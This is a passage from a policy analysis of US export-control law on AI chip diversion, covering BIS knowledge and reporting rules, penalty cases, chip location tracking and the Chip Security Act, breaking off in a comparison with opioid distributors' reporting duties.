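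Export Law Blog points out that the definition of "knowledge" does not specify when a company, as opposed to one of its employees, knows something. BIS warns in its guidance to exporters that it can impute an employee's knowledge to the firm. If a sales manager in Singapore hears that a customer is relabeling crates, his employer may therefore "know" it even if he tells nobody. The guidance is not a formal interpretation of the regulations, so a company could still contest this.

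BIS also says there that a company may rely on what the customer tells it, and has no duty to investigate, if nothing in the information that reaches it looks suspicious. Once a red flag appears, the company must ask about the use, the user and the destination, and then reassess. BIS's examples of red flags include a customer with little or no business background and an order for advanced computing goods whose ultimate owner is uncertain. Many honest young neoclouds fit the first description, so a red flag does not prove wrongdoing.

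If the answers don't remove the doubt, the seller should either drop the sale or give BIS the relevant information and wait. Either course satisfies the guidance, but BIS gets information only from the second. Teter told the House committees that Nvidia had blocked several prospective deals involving Supermicro after looking into who would buy the servers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Lawyer Says He Told Huang Right Away About Megaspeed Sales Block* (2026). Refusals like these keep a seller out of trouble, but if the seller tells nobody why it refused, the buyer can take the same order to another server maker.

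### The ban on dealing in diverted goods

Once a company knows that a violation has occurred in connection with an item, it may not sell, store, transport, finance or "otherwise service" that item, or negotiate to do so. For an AI chip, this rules out repairs and spare parts, and probably technical support and firmware updates. BIS treats a request to service equipment with a doubtful license history as a red flag.

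The ban applies to the diverted goods rather than to the customer. If Nvidia learned that a neocloud had illegally sent 48 of its 1,000 chips to Shenzhen, Nvidia could not service those 48 but could still support the other 952. However, any new order from that neocloud would raise an obvious red flag.

A company can ask BIS for permission to do what the ban forbids, but it must first tell the bureau about the violation. This is the closest current law comes to a general duty to report someone else's diversion. It is weak because a seller that doesn't want to service diverted chips needs no permission, and smugglers are unlikely to request warranty repairs. The rule might matter more for tracking. A chipmaker that finds a diverted chip through its own software could arguably be servicing the chip if it keeps the software running to see where the chip goes next. The safe course would be to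 ask BIS for permission, which would require reporting the diversion.

### When a report is compulsory

A seller must report when something it has told the government stops being true. The EAR treat every statement to BIS as continuing in effect. Anyone who made one must notify BIS immediately and in writing on receiving information that would lead "a reasonably prudent person" to know that a material fact has changed or may change. This test is stricter than the knowledge standard because a careless company can fail it without being aware of the change. If a chipmaker named a data center in Malaysia on its license application and then received a signed reply from a chip near Shanghai, it would have to tell BIS.

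The law is less clear if the sale needed no license. Exporters still file shipment details with the government, including the destination. Read broadly, the rule requires an exporter to correct a filing that named Malaysia if the chips turn up in China. A narrower reading requires no correction, because the filing was true when the exporter made it and a new owner resold the chips later. The rule sets no end date, which favors the broad reading, but a well-advised company would argue for the narrow one. BIS could resolve this with brief guidance.

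The same rule covers statements made during an investigation. Nvidia gave US officials a count of Megaspeed's chips that Bloomberg found to be 50,000 short. If Nvidia supplied that count for the inquiry and later learned of a material error, it had to correct the count, and may have done so privately.

BIS can also make reporting a condition of a license, and breaking that condition is a violation. Avellar and Grunewald note that Data Center Validated End Users, which are operators that BIS has approved in advance, must already report twice a year and keep inventory logs, which ordinary recordkeeping rules do not cover. A dishonest operator could falsify its log. If the seller's license also required it to report any chip it could not account for, BIS would have a second record to compare with the operator's.

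BIS has required companies to report other people's old violations before. When the United States lifted its embargo on Libya in 2004, some equipment was already there illegally. BIS let companies work on certain items without a license if they reported, within 90 days of starting work, everything they knew about how each item had reached Libya. BIS made this narrow rule by regulation.

The remote access rule of November 2026 makes compulsory reports much more likely, because exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries. Martin reports that BIS considers all five to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". *Nvidia misses its 10-Q date and re-checks controlled chip shipments in Taiwan* (Second Order by TKN, 2026) dates the requirement to November 19.

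To sell chips to Kuala Lumpur under a license, a chipmaker must file an application, and the statements in it must stay true. BIS can also attach reporting conditions. A chipmaker that sold to a Malaysian neocloud in 2025 may have had no further duty to report to BIS about the chips, but if it made the same sale today, it would have to tell BIS when it learned they had been moved. The new license requirement does little about chips exported earlier, and smugglers can move to a country it doesn't cover. The requirement also burdens honest buyers. Rudometkin, the reseller with a hub in Malaysia, complained to Martin that customers who had already passed screening faced "an entirely new layer of compliance".

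Under these rules, blocking Megaspeed did not by itself require Nvidia to report. Nvidia would have had to report only if it had an earlier statement to correct or a license condition to meet. If it told BIS nothing, as some accounts of Teter's testimony suggest, it may well have acted lawfully.

### What self-disclosure earns

Self-disclosure covers a company's own violations. The company notifies BIS as soon as possible after finding a significant violation, then has 180 days to submit a full account. BIS recommends reviewing the past five years of exports.

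The reward is a lower starting point for the fine. BIS first decides whether a case is "egregious", mainly by looking at how willful the conduct was, how much the company knew and how much harm it did. For an illegal shipment worth $10 million, or about 220 GB300 chips at $45,000 each, the base penalty can be as high as:

| Type of case | Company disclosed it | BIS found out another way |
|---|---|---|
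| Not egregious | $5 million | $10 million |
| Egregious | $10 million | $20 million |

BIS then adjusts the figure for other factors. Since April 2023, one factor that raises it has been a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation, according to WTTL's *Axelrod Clarifies Self-Disclosure Policy*. BIS wrote that policy into its regulations in September 2024. But the policy covers only a company's own violations, so a chipmaker that discovers a customer's diversion and says nothing falls under it only if the chipmaker broke the law itself by continuing to supply or service the diverted chips.

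The credit has other limits. BIS gives it only if the company discloses before the government has learned much the same facts from another source and opened an inquiry. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, so a supplier that found a related violation of its own in 2025 might have been too late. Senior management must also authorize the disclosure, so the company gets no credit if a compliance officer goes to BIS without that approval.

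Under a Justice Department policy of March 2026, a company that discloses a possible crime, cooperates and fixes the problem can expect not to be prosecuted, with limited exceptions. Akin's *DOJ National Security Division Clarifies Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process* (2026) warns that a disclosure made only to BIS does not qualify, so an exporter that wants this protection must also disclose to the department.

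A company can also earn credit by reporting others. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exporters Under Increasing Pressure to Disclose Violations* explains that if a company's tip leads to enforcement action, BIS will count it in the company's favor in any later case against it, even an unrelated one. This credit is most useful to companies that expect to be in trouble, so a chipmaker that is confident of its own compliance gains almost nothing by informing on a customer.

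### What violators have paid

The maximum civil penalty for each violation is $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. *U.S. Export Controls and Sanctions Regulatory Agencies Increase Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025) gives the dollar figure, and the government did not adjust it for inflation this year, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026). Twice the value is the larger amount for any sale above about $187,000, the price of little more than four GB300s. Criminal penalties apply only to willful violations and include fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also bar a company from exporting at all.

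Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, paid the civil maximum in February 2026. It had shipped ion implanters without a license to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. BIS (2026) valued the goods at about $126 million and set the penalty at twice their value, $252 million. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026) counts 56 shipments or attempts. At the fixed maximum of $374,474 each, the penalty would have been about $21 million.

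Applied Materials knew where its machines were going, but the dispute was about whether it knew that the law applied. BIS had told the company in a 2020 letter that certain sales to SMIC needed a license, and Arnold & Porter describes the route through Korea as an attempt to bypass the controls. According to Kharon (2026), BIS found that the company had "incorrectly concluded" that assembly in Korea made the goods foreign, and that it had feared losing $1 billion a year in business while it waited for a license. Companies with that much money at stake are more likely to reach the conclusion that suits them. The Justice Department closed its own inquiry without charges.

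Seagate's $300 million settlement in 2023, over hard drives sold to Huawei, remains BIS's largest penalty, according to Manufacturing Dive. *What BIS Enforcement Shows About the VSD Decision*, an anonymous compliance guide, puts the value of the drives at about $1.1 billion, which would make the penalty 27 percent of that value, compared with 200 percent for Applied Materials. According to the guide, Seagate made no self-disclosure and kept shipping after a supplier had warned it in writing.

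Cadence, which sells chip design software, agreed in July 2025 to pay $140 million over exports to China. The case is the clearest example of knowing conduct because the company pleaded guilty. Carlson (2025), in *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties*, stresses that the parallel BIS settlement rested not only on actual knowledge but also on what Cadence had "reason to know", including its awareness of a high probability. A chipmaker that keeps selling until it is certain of diversion therefore risks liability.

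These settlements don't show how much a company saves by disclosing its own violations. Applied Materials paid the maximum penalty, so it probably received no credit for disclosing, but Seagate apparently did not disclose either and paid a far smaller share of its sales. The difference between those two penalties is larger than the discount in BIS's guidelines, so a company's lawyers can't estimate with much confidence how much more it would pay if it didn't disclose. All three companies also paid for their own sales, not for failing to report a customer's.

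Penalties that grow with sales correct one weakness of a fixed fine, which is that it gives a seller less reason to report a larger customer. Suppose a chipmaker with a 75 percent margin keeps supplying a customer that it knows is diverting chips, and stands to lose future sales equal to the illegal ones. If the penalty is twice the illegal sales, and the cost of making the report is ignored, reporting is more profitable once the chance of exposure passes 27 percent, whatever the customer's size. With the same ratio of penalty to sales as Seagate's, the chance would have to exceed 73 percent.

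Denial of export privileges would hurt Nvidia far more than any fine, but the threat is hard to believe because denial would cut off lawful customers around the world, and the government takes a quarter of the proceeds from licensed H200 sales to China. A suspended denial order is a more credible threat. BIS imposed one on Applied Materials, and it takes effect only if the company breaks its settlement within three years.

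### How a tracking signal changes liability

A signed reply that places a chip near Shanghai gives the seller something close to positive knowledge of its location. If the seller has no license for the chip to be there, it can no longer plead ignorance. It must stop servicing the chip, may have to correct its license application, and has a strong reason to disclose any violation of its own. Investigators can also later find the seller's dated record of the signal. The law therefore encourages a company that has tracking switched on to be honest, or at least cautious.

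A chip that stops responding is much weaker evidence of diversion. Avellar and Grunewald cite a fault rate of 0.45 percent a year. If smugglers divert 0.1 percent of chips each year and every diverted chip stops responding, then only 18 percent of the chips that stop responding have been diverted, or 0.1/(0.1 + 0.45). If smugglers divert 1 percent, the share is 69 percent. These diversion rates are invented, but they show that one unresponsive chip is a red flag in some markets and close to awareness of a high probability of diversion in others. In either case, the seller should ask for an explanation before it ships more.

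A company that dislikes these consequences may prefer not to collect the signal. The ban on self-blinding only partly prevents this. BIS tells exporters not to cut off information that would ordinarily reach them, which plainly covers a chipmaker that switches off a working tracking service because of what it might reveal. But a chipmaker that never built such a service hasn't cut off any information, and it has no duty to look for diversion unless there is a red flag.

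Fleet Intelligence falls between these cases. Nvidia receives the data, but the published design sends alerts to the customer. If no one at Nvidia reads them, BIS would have to show that Nvidia chose not to know. Its penalty guidelines distinguish between business processes designed to keep a company from knowing and those that have the same effect but exist for legitimate reasons. Nvidia could fairly reply that it built the service for maintenance, but that defense weakened on November 30, when it began to describe the service as a way to verify location.

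As tracking spreads, chipmakers also have less excuse for not checking where their chips are. When BIS sets a penalty, it considers what a company should have known from "all readily available information" and with reasonable diligence. In 2022, that information could hardly have included a chip's location. Now Nvidia gives tracking software away and customers have enrolled more than 100,000 chips, so a chipmaker that ignored a red flag and left the software off would struggle to call the information unavailable. But this affects the size of a penalty once BIS has found a violation, and does not require a seller with no red flags to start tracking.

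### Investors and insiders

Investors can put pressure on a chipmaker faster than BIS can. On December 4, 2026, Nvidia told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that weaknesses in its internal controls over financial reporting had kept it from filing its quarterly report on time, according to ABC News' *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026). Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026) reports that Nvidia had not missed a quarterly deadline since 2006 and that its shares fell 7.8 percent. For a company worth $1 trillion, far less than Nvidia, that fall would be a loss of $78 billion, about 300 times what Applied Materials paid.

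*Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia mainly blamed the weaknesses on senior managers, who had not disclosed personal relationships as company policy required and had "failed to set an appropriate tone at the top". The fall therefore should not be treated entirely as a penalty for diversion, although the board is also investigating possible breaches of export control rules. Second Order by TKN adds that Nvidia is rechecking certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan, has withdrawn its earlier assurances about its controls, and says the weaknesses caused no misstatement of past results.

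Nvidia also said that the outcomes of hotline reports about a former executive had not reached the right people, according to Bot Mutiny. No public evidence connects those reports with diverted chips. But an employee's warning about a customer could also fail to reach the right people, and BIS considers failing to pass such knowledge to senior officials a possible form of self-blinding.

Securities law is a poor substitute for a duty to report. It punishes statements that mislead investors, and one customer's diversion may be too small to matter to them. A company can also avoid misleading investors by saying less. On November 18, 2026, a shareholder filed a derivative suit against Huang and other Nvidia officers and directors over the company's statements about Megaspeed. A shareholder brings such a suit on the company's behalf, so any damages would normally go to Nvidia. The complaint so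 far contains only allegations. In the Applied Materials case, the SEC closed its inquiry without taking action.

Employees may be a better source of reports, because they see things that neither investors nor BIS can. Someone who reports an export violation may already qualify for a reward if the violation also involves sanctions, and the SEC pays for tips about securities violations. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill that Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would create a reward program at BIS, funded by fines. A reward of one tenth of the Applied Materials penalty would have been about $25 million.

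A reward of that size would give a junior employee a reason to speak up even when a senior executive was part of the scheme. It would also make it riskier for the company to keep quiet, since any employee who saw an alert could report it. But the program can pay rewards only if the government collects the fines that fund it. A chipmaker that only keeps quiet about a customer owes no fine under current law, and the shell company that did the smuggling has often disappeared.

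### Strict liability, negligence or a safe harbor

BIS can penalize a company for its own unlicensed exports without proving knowledge. Coastal PVA Technology, a California company that sold brushes to SMIC, told BIS it had not known the sales were prohibited but still paid more than $1.5 million, according to Kharon. The seller's knowledge does matter when someone else later diverts the goods, and lawmakers could change that rule.

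Take the earlier invented example, in which the customer really is diverting chips, dropping it costs the seller $100 million, a report costs $5 million, and there is a 30 percent chance of exposure. The penalty is $300 million wherever one applies. Current law also leaves the seller another option, which is to block the customer and tell nobody. The expected costs, in millions of dollars, are:

| Rule | Does not look | Looks, keeps selling | Looks, blocks quietly | Looks, reports |
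|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge standard | 30 | 120 | 100 | 105 |
| Strict liability | 120 | 120 | 190 | 405 |
| Strict liability with a safe harbor for prompt reporters | 120 | 120 | 190 | 105 |
| Negligence, if due care means looking and reporting | 120 | 120 | 190 | 105 |

Under the knowledge standard, a seller spends least by not checking for diversion. If it does check and finds some, it does best to stop selling to the customer without reporting it. Strict liability makes the seller pay for any diversion that comes to light, so it would choose its customers more carefully. But it also makes reporting very expensive, because the report triggers the penalty. Even with BIS's usual discount, which forgives half the penalty, reporting would still cost the seller $255 million.

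A safe harbor addresses a problem created by strict liability, but it would do little if BIS simply added it to current law, because an innocent seller that reports a customer already pays no penalty. It would mainly help a seller that had ignored warning signs in earlier sales and feared that a report would reveal this.

Negligence and strict liability with a safe harbor look the same in the table because the table assumes that checks always work. Suppose they catch only half of all diversions. Under strict liability, a seller that checked and missed a diversion still faces the penalty, so checking lowers its average cost by only $7.5 million, to $112.5 million. Under negligence, a seller that took due care owes nothing for what it missed, so checking lowers its average cost by $52.5 million, to $67.5 million. Negligence is therefore the better rule while tracking remains imperfect.

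Under a due-care standard, companies and BIS would argue over what due care requires. BIS could reduce these disputes by specifying the checks, such as comparing the serial numbers of delivered chips with those of the chips that respond. In 2004 BIS proposed judging exporters by what a reasonable person would have known and adding a safe harbor, but the old definition of knowledge is still in force.

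None of these rules would work if diversion were rarely discovered. With a one-in-ten chance of exposure, a seller that did not look for diversion would face an expected cost of only $40 million, even under a negligence standard. For reporting to cost the seller less than not looking, the penalty would have to exceed $950 million. That is about seven times the $133 million of sales that bring in $100 million of profit, while the current maximum penalty is twice the sales.

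## The Chip Security Act's duty to report

Compulsory location checks would make diversion more likely to be discovered. The Chip Security Act combines such checks with a duty to report problems to BIS, but that duty has changed substantially since 2025. The original bill required license holders to report credible information about a misplaced chip. A June 2026 version has a stricter trigger for reporting but allows the Commerce Department to choose not to create a duty.

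### From separate bill to defense bill

Eight House members from both parties introduced the bill on May 15, 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The text of Senator Tom Cotton's companion bill, published by the U.S. Congress, had the same reporting clause. Commerce would have had 180 days to set up the location checks and the reporting. In July 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) extended both deadlines to a year.

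Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who sponsored the Chip Security Act, drafted an amendment in August 2025 to add it to the annual defense bill, but the attempt failed. His draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), kept the original trigger and the one-year deadline. It also contained a drafter's unanswered question about Commerce's power to keep records on exported chips: "What is the record that is required to be maintained?"

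On March 26, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten bill, by a vote of 42–0 according to wtfvote.us' bill-tracking page *Chip Security Act*. The Supermicro co-founder's indictment a week earlier had added urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

Congressional leaders have since agreed to attach the bill and two other chip bills to the fiscal 2027 defense bill. The last lawmaker whose approval they needed, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, gave it on December 3, 2026 (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is dated December 8. The next day, the Russian state news agency РИА Новости described it as tightening limits on chip exports to China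 (*В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай*, 2026).

Both chambers must still pass the defense bill and the president must sign it, but Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. Negotiators may have changed the reporting clause since June 28, 2026, when Huizenga included its full text in another amendment, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

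The other two bills barely affect reporting. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, so a new license could not explain why a Blackwell chip was in Shanghai. It also targets Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in foreign data centers, which a location check cannot detect because the chips are where they should be. Huizenga's June text directs Commerce to look for ways to verify whether someone has illegally "accessed" a chip, but its reporting clause covers only diversion. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines.

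### What the clause requires

The database AGORA has an archived copy of the original House bill, AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025). Its reporting clause differs from the June 2026 version in almost every respect:

| | May 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Is the duty certain? | Yes, Commerce "shall require" reports | No, Commerce's final rule "may include" the duty |
| Who reports? | Anyone with a license or other authorization to export, re-export or transfer the chip | Not specified; Commerce must seek public comment |
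| What triggers a report? | Credible information of a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | A check fails to confirm that the chip has not been illegally diverted to a "destination of concern"; includes evidence of tampering |
| How fast? | "Promptly" | After a "reasonable time" to verify or repair the check |
| To whom? | The under secretary who runs BIS | BIS |
| What is the penalty? | None in the bill | The same as for other violations of the Export Control Reform Act |
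| When is the rule due? | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |

The new trigger is the biggest improvement. The June text would require a company to report when it lacks evidence that all is well, whereas the original clause required evidence that something was wrong. Teter indicated that in 2025 he might not have been troubled by 50 chips his company could not locate. Under the original clause, a company with that view could have argued that the gap was not credible information that anything was wrong. Under the new trigger, it would have to report the chips whatever it suspected, because nobody had confirmed where they were.

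However, the duty may never take effect. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House committee approved in March, which ordered a final rule "that includes a reporting requirement". The day before the committee vote, FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, listed mandatory reporting among the bill's main features. By the end of June, the wording had changed to "may include". If Congress enacts the June wording, a commerce secretary who considers reporting a nuisance to exporters can leave the requirement out of the rule.

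The June text also narrows what a company must report. The original clause covered a chip in any place, or with any user, other than the one in the license application. The new clause covers a chip in a destination of concern, which is a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that Commerce chooses. It does not cover a chip that moved from an approved Malaysian bank to an unapproved company next door, which the original clause would have covered.

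Shao (2026), in *Chip Wall*, criticized the bill for lacking enforcement mechanisms. The June text improves on this by treating a breach as an export violation, but the size of the fine is uncertain. The civil maximum for most chip sales is twice the value of the transaction. A failure to report is not a sale, so lawyers could dispute which transaction counts. The alternative is a fixed maximum of $374,474, which would mean little to a seller with $100 million of profit at stake. If BIS counted each unreported chip as a separate violation, that maximum would rise to about $18 million for 48 chips.

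Companies would also have plenty of time to prepare. If the president signs the defense bill at the end of December 2026, Commerce would have until the end of 2027 to issue the final rule. Under the original 180-day timeline, the duty to report would have started around the end of June 2027. Rehman notes that any improved checks might not be required until about four years after enactment.

### Why the duty comes with location checks

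A duty to report achieves little if companies don't know where their chips are, because they could comply without reporting anything to BIS. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026), Dorsey, formerly of the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, writes of the most advanced chips that "we have no idea where they go".

Location checks without a duty to report would achieve more, but the seller could still act on a warning privately. In the earlier invented example, not looking had an expected cost of $30 million, quietly blocking the customer cost $100 million and reporting cost $105 million. Compulsory checks would remove the $30 million option, to the extent that they worked. The seller would then block the customer without telling BIS, because that would cost $5 million less than reporting.

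When checks are compulsory, adding a duty to report can make reporting a chipmaker's cheapest option with a modest fine. If the chance of exposure is 30 percent, a penalty for silence of more than about $17 million would be enough. Without compulsory checks, a penalty for failing to look would have to exceed $250 million to have the same effect. Requiring both checks and reporting therefore lets Congress rely on fines that BIS might plausibly impose.

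This advantage exists only if the checks can fail. Since July 2025, drafts of the bill have accepted on-site audits and certifications by American companies as alternatives to ping-based verification. A company that certifies its own chips decides whether anything has gone wrong, and it never has to report if it always certifies that the chips are accounted for. The June text limits this option to companies with continuous, secure control of their chips, including during repair and disposal. Commerce could also accept certifications from other companies it considers reliable.

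Rehman objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice, so operators could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. Prosecutors allege similar conduct in the Supermicro case. With one audit a year, a chip diverted at a random time would also go unnoticed for six months on average, even if every audit were perfect.

### A chip that replies from the wrong country

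Suppose a server maker buys chips from Nvidia and exports them under license to a neocloud in Malaysia. Nvidia runs the location checks. Then a chip licensed for Kuala Lumpur sends a signed reply from near Shanghai.

This is credible information by any reasonable reading, but the May 2025 bill would require the server maker, which holds the license, to report it. Nvidia, which has the signal, would have no duty under the clause unless it also held an authorization for the chip. It would not have to tell the server maker either, so the server maker might not have the information it was required to report.

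Under the June text, the check has clearly failed to confirm that the chip is not in China. Commerce would have to decide in its rule whether Nvidia, the server maker or the neocloud must report this. Nvidia is the obvious choice because it sees the reply first. The June text does not rule this out, because its exemption for manufacturers covers only companies that fabricate chips but don't design them, such as TSMC.

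The company would also get a reasonable time to verify or repair the check. That might take weeks for a silent chip, but Nvidia could test within hours whether a landmark server was faulty by having other servers challenge the same chip. Neither version of the bill forbids the company to warn the neocloud before it tells BIS, and such a warning would give a smuggler time to unplug the other chips.

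If the reply came from Bangkok instead, the May 2025 bill would still require a report, because the license application named Kuala Lumpur. The June text would require one only if Commerce had added Thailand to the destinations of concern. Moving the chip to Thailand may itself be a violation, and it may also be a first step toward moving it to China.

Chips licensed for use in China, as some H200s are, pose a harder problem because a ping cannot show which company in a city has them. The original clause explicitly covered diversion to the wrong user. The June wording refers to chips diverted "to" a destination of concern, so a company could argue that a chip already in China can't be diverted there. An on-site audit might reveal that a chip had moved to another company, but it is unclear whether anyone would have to report it.

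### A chip that stops replying

The two versions differ most when a chip stops responding. Under the May 2025 bill, the license holder would probably not have to report this alone, since a landmark server can't distinguish a broken chip from a stolen one. The license holder would have to report evidence that someone had disabled the check, but it could seldom get such evidence without visiting the site. If a smuggler unplugged the server containing the chip, the license holder would have little to report.

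Under the June text, the silence itself would lead to a report if nobody restored the check or verified the chip another way within a reasonable time. An honest operator may need several weeks to get a spare part, but a smuggler can fly a server from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen in a day. If Commerce allowed 60 days, the chip could have been in China for almost two months before BIS heard of it.

The text also does not specify who must report when a chip stops sending its signal. Nvidia would notice the missing signal, but the neocloud would have the chip or the repair record. A sensible rule would require the neocloud to answer Nvidia within the grace period, and require Nvidia to report if the answer was missing or unconvincing. If only the neocloud had to report, the company most likely to be hiding something would be reporting on itself.

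A chip still in its crate also sends no signal. Commerce would need to decide when the checks begin, because a buyer could otherwise claim that missing chips were in storage awaiting installation. As with Megaspeed's crates in Malaysia, only an audit that included opening the boxes could show whether the chips were there.

### A chip resold twice

Now suppose the neocloud sells one of its servers to a university in Jakarta, which later sells it to a local broker. The server maker that first exported it hasn't heard about either sale. Its license application names Kuala Lumpur, but the company no longer knows where the chips are supposed to be.

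The May 2025 bill handles this case badly because it could require unnecessary reports and miss useful ones. If the server maker learned that a chip was in Jakarta, it would have to report it even if the resale was legal, because the clause compares the chip's location with the original application. It would not have to report anything if it learned nothing. The neocloud would have its own duty if it had obtained a license to re-export the server. But the university might not have needed a license to sell to a broker in the same city, and it would then have no duty to report, even though it knew more about the latest buyer than the other sellers did.

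The June text would produce fewer false alarms. As long as the chip kept replying from Jakarta, the check would confirm that it was not in China, and nobody would have to report a lawful resale. If the chip stopped replying, Nvidia would notice but would not know whom to ask. The university, which would know the broker's name, would not know that the chip had stopped replying.

Commerce could close this gap by keeping a record of every exported chip's location and current end user. The bill has included the power to do so since May 2025 but has never made the record mandatory, as Rehman argues it should. The June text would let Commerce collect the information from anyone involved in designing, selling, guarding or distributing the chips. A seller would not have to report a resale unless Commerce asked.

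Chips exported before the rule takes effect are a related gap. The June text requires checks only on chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country once the rule applies. A chip already in Malaysia would need a check when its owner lawfully resold it, but a smuggler would be unlikely to install one before an illegal sale.

### Who holds the location data

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund considers it a privacy protection that companies would keep the location data. A breach at one chipmaker would expose fewer data centers than a breach of a government database covering them all, and BIS would not have to sift through millions of routine replies.

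But the bill does not guarantee that the data will stay with companies. Both versions allow Commerce to verify a chip's location and ownership "in a manner the Secretary determines appropriate" and to keep the record of locations and users. The May 2025 bill let Commerce demand information for the record from license holders, and the June text extends that power to cover nearly everyone in the supply chain. Commerce might use these powers sparingly, but a customer that wanted a firm promise would have to look for it in the final rule or in its own country's privacy law.

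Critics who distrust the chipmakers worry instead that a company with a stake in the outcome would judge its own evidence. The original clause does not define "credible", so an employee could find the customer's explanation more credible than the signal. The June text leaves less room for this, but a company would still decide whether a repair explained a gap and whether it had allowed enough time. BIS would not see the cases the company closed.

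Commerce could partly address both concerns by requiring chipmakers to report totals for each customer. Each month, for example, a chipmaker might report that a customer had received 1,000 chips, of which 940 had passed their checks, 12 were under repair and 48 were unaccounted for. These figures would reveal no addresses or workloads. BIS could then request documents for a random sample of the repairs, so a chipmaker that invented repairs would risk being caught. A chipmaker could still falsify the number of chips that had passed, but that would mean making a false statement to BIS rather than judging a case leniently.

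### The burden of reporting

Semiconductor lobbying groups claim that the bill would constrain the American chip industry, according to an NBC News report in Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*. As a complaint about reporting, this has more force against the June trigger than the original one, because checks fail often, while credible information of diversion should be rare.

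Avellar and Grunewald cite a replacement rate of 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, ordinary faults would silence 4,500 of every million exported chips each year, or about 12 a day, before counting network failures. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the March version would cost the government $12 million from 2026 through 2031, including $1 million in 2026. That leaves about $2.2 million a year from 2027 through 2031. If BIS spent all of it on reviewing those reports, it would have less than $500 for each silent chip.

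The grace period should remove most of the innocent cases. An operator that returns a failed chip to the manufacturer has a record of it, and a chipmaker could match the serial numbers automatically. Companies could also report in batches. A chipmaker that already runs a location service would need only a little extra software, although a small reseller without one might reasonably ask to rely on the chipmaker's reports.

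The complaint about duplicate reports is fair, because unless Commerce names one responsible company, the chipmaker, the server maker and the distributor might all report the same failed chip for fear of a penalty. Companies may also worry that a report will draw attention to their own earlier sales. Neither version of the bill protects a company that reports in good faith, so a seller with that worry would have a reason to stretch the grace period as long as it could.

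### Changes that would close the gaps

The following changes would deal with most of these problems:

- Oblige Commerce to include a reporting duty in the final rule, as the March 2026 version did.
- Make the company that runs the location checks report their failures, and make license holders report what they learn in other ways. One report on a chip should satisfy the duty for everyone.
- Cover any unauthorized country or user, as the May 2025 bill did.
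- Set deadlines. Three days would be enough for a reply from a destination of concern, and 30 days for a silent chip unless its owner documents a fault or a delayed repair.
- Make each seller record the new owner and location before a resale, and keep it responsible for the chip until it has done so.
- Require monthly totals from every company that runs checks, even when it has no missing chips, so that BIS can distinguish a clean result from a check that nobody ran.
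- Include unannounced visits wherever a company relies on audits.
- Base the maximum fine for silence on the value of the unreported chips.
- Forbid companies to warn a customer about a report, and limit the use of an honest report against the company that made it.

If Congress enacts the June wording unchanged, Commerce could still make many of these changes in its final rule or through license conditions. But a later secretary could remove them in the same way, so a duty meant to last would have to be in the statute.

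## How reporting duties worked for opioid distributors and banks

For decades, US drug distributors and banks have been required to report their own customers. Distributors must tell the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) about pharmacies that place suspicious orders, and banks must tell the Treasury about customers who make suspicious transactions. For years the largest distributor reported almost nothing, while banks and other financial firms now file millions of reports a year. Much of the difference comes from how much a company loses by filing a report, and a chipmaker could end up in the distributor's position or the banks'.

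### The distributors' duty

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 allows opioid painkillers to pass only between businesses and practitioners registered with the DEA until they reach a patient. Distributors buy the drugs from manufacturers and sell them to pharmacies. Each distributor must run a system to detect suspicious orders, which the rules define as orders of unusual size or frequency, or orders far from the normal pattern. A distributor that finds one must notify the DEA and not fill the order, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019). A distributor that reports an order therefore loses at least that sale, and may lose the customer.

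Manufacturers and distributors also report their transactions in the most tightly controlled drugs to a DEA database called ARCOS, whether or not the orders look suspicious. About 1,250 companies report more than 72 million transactions a year, according to *Drug Control* (2020), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. In principle, the DEA can use this data to check whether suppliers are reporting suspicious orders. If a small-town pharmacy buys far more pills than nearby pharmacies and no supplier has reported it, the DEA can ask the suppliers why. BIS has no comparably complete sales data for chips.

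### Sixteen reports from 1.6 million orders

McKesson, one of the largest American drug distributors, agreed to a $13.25 million penalty in 2008 over its handling of suspicious orders. It then designed a compliance program but did not fully follow it, according to the Justice Department's *McKesson Agrees to Pay Record $150 Million Settlement*. From June 2008 through May 2013, McKesson processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled substances in Colorado and reported 16 of them as suspicious, all related to one customer it had recently dropped.

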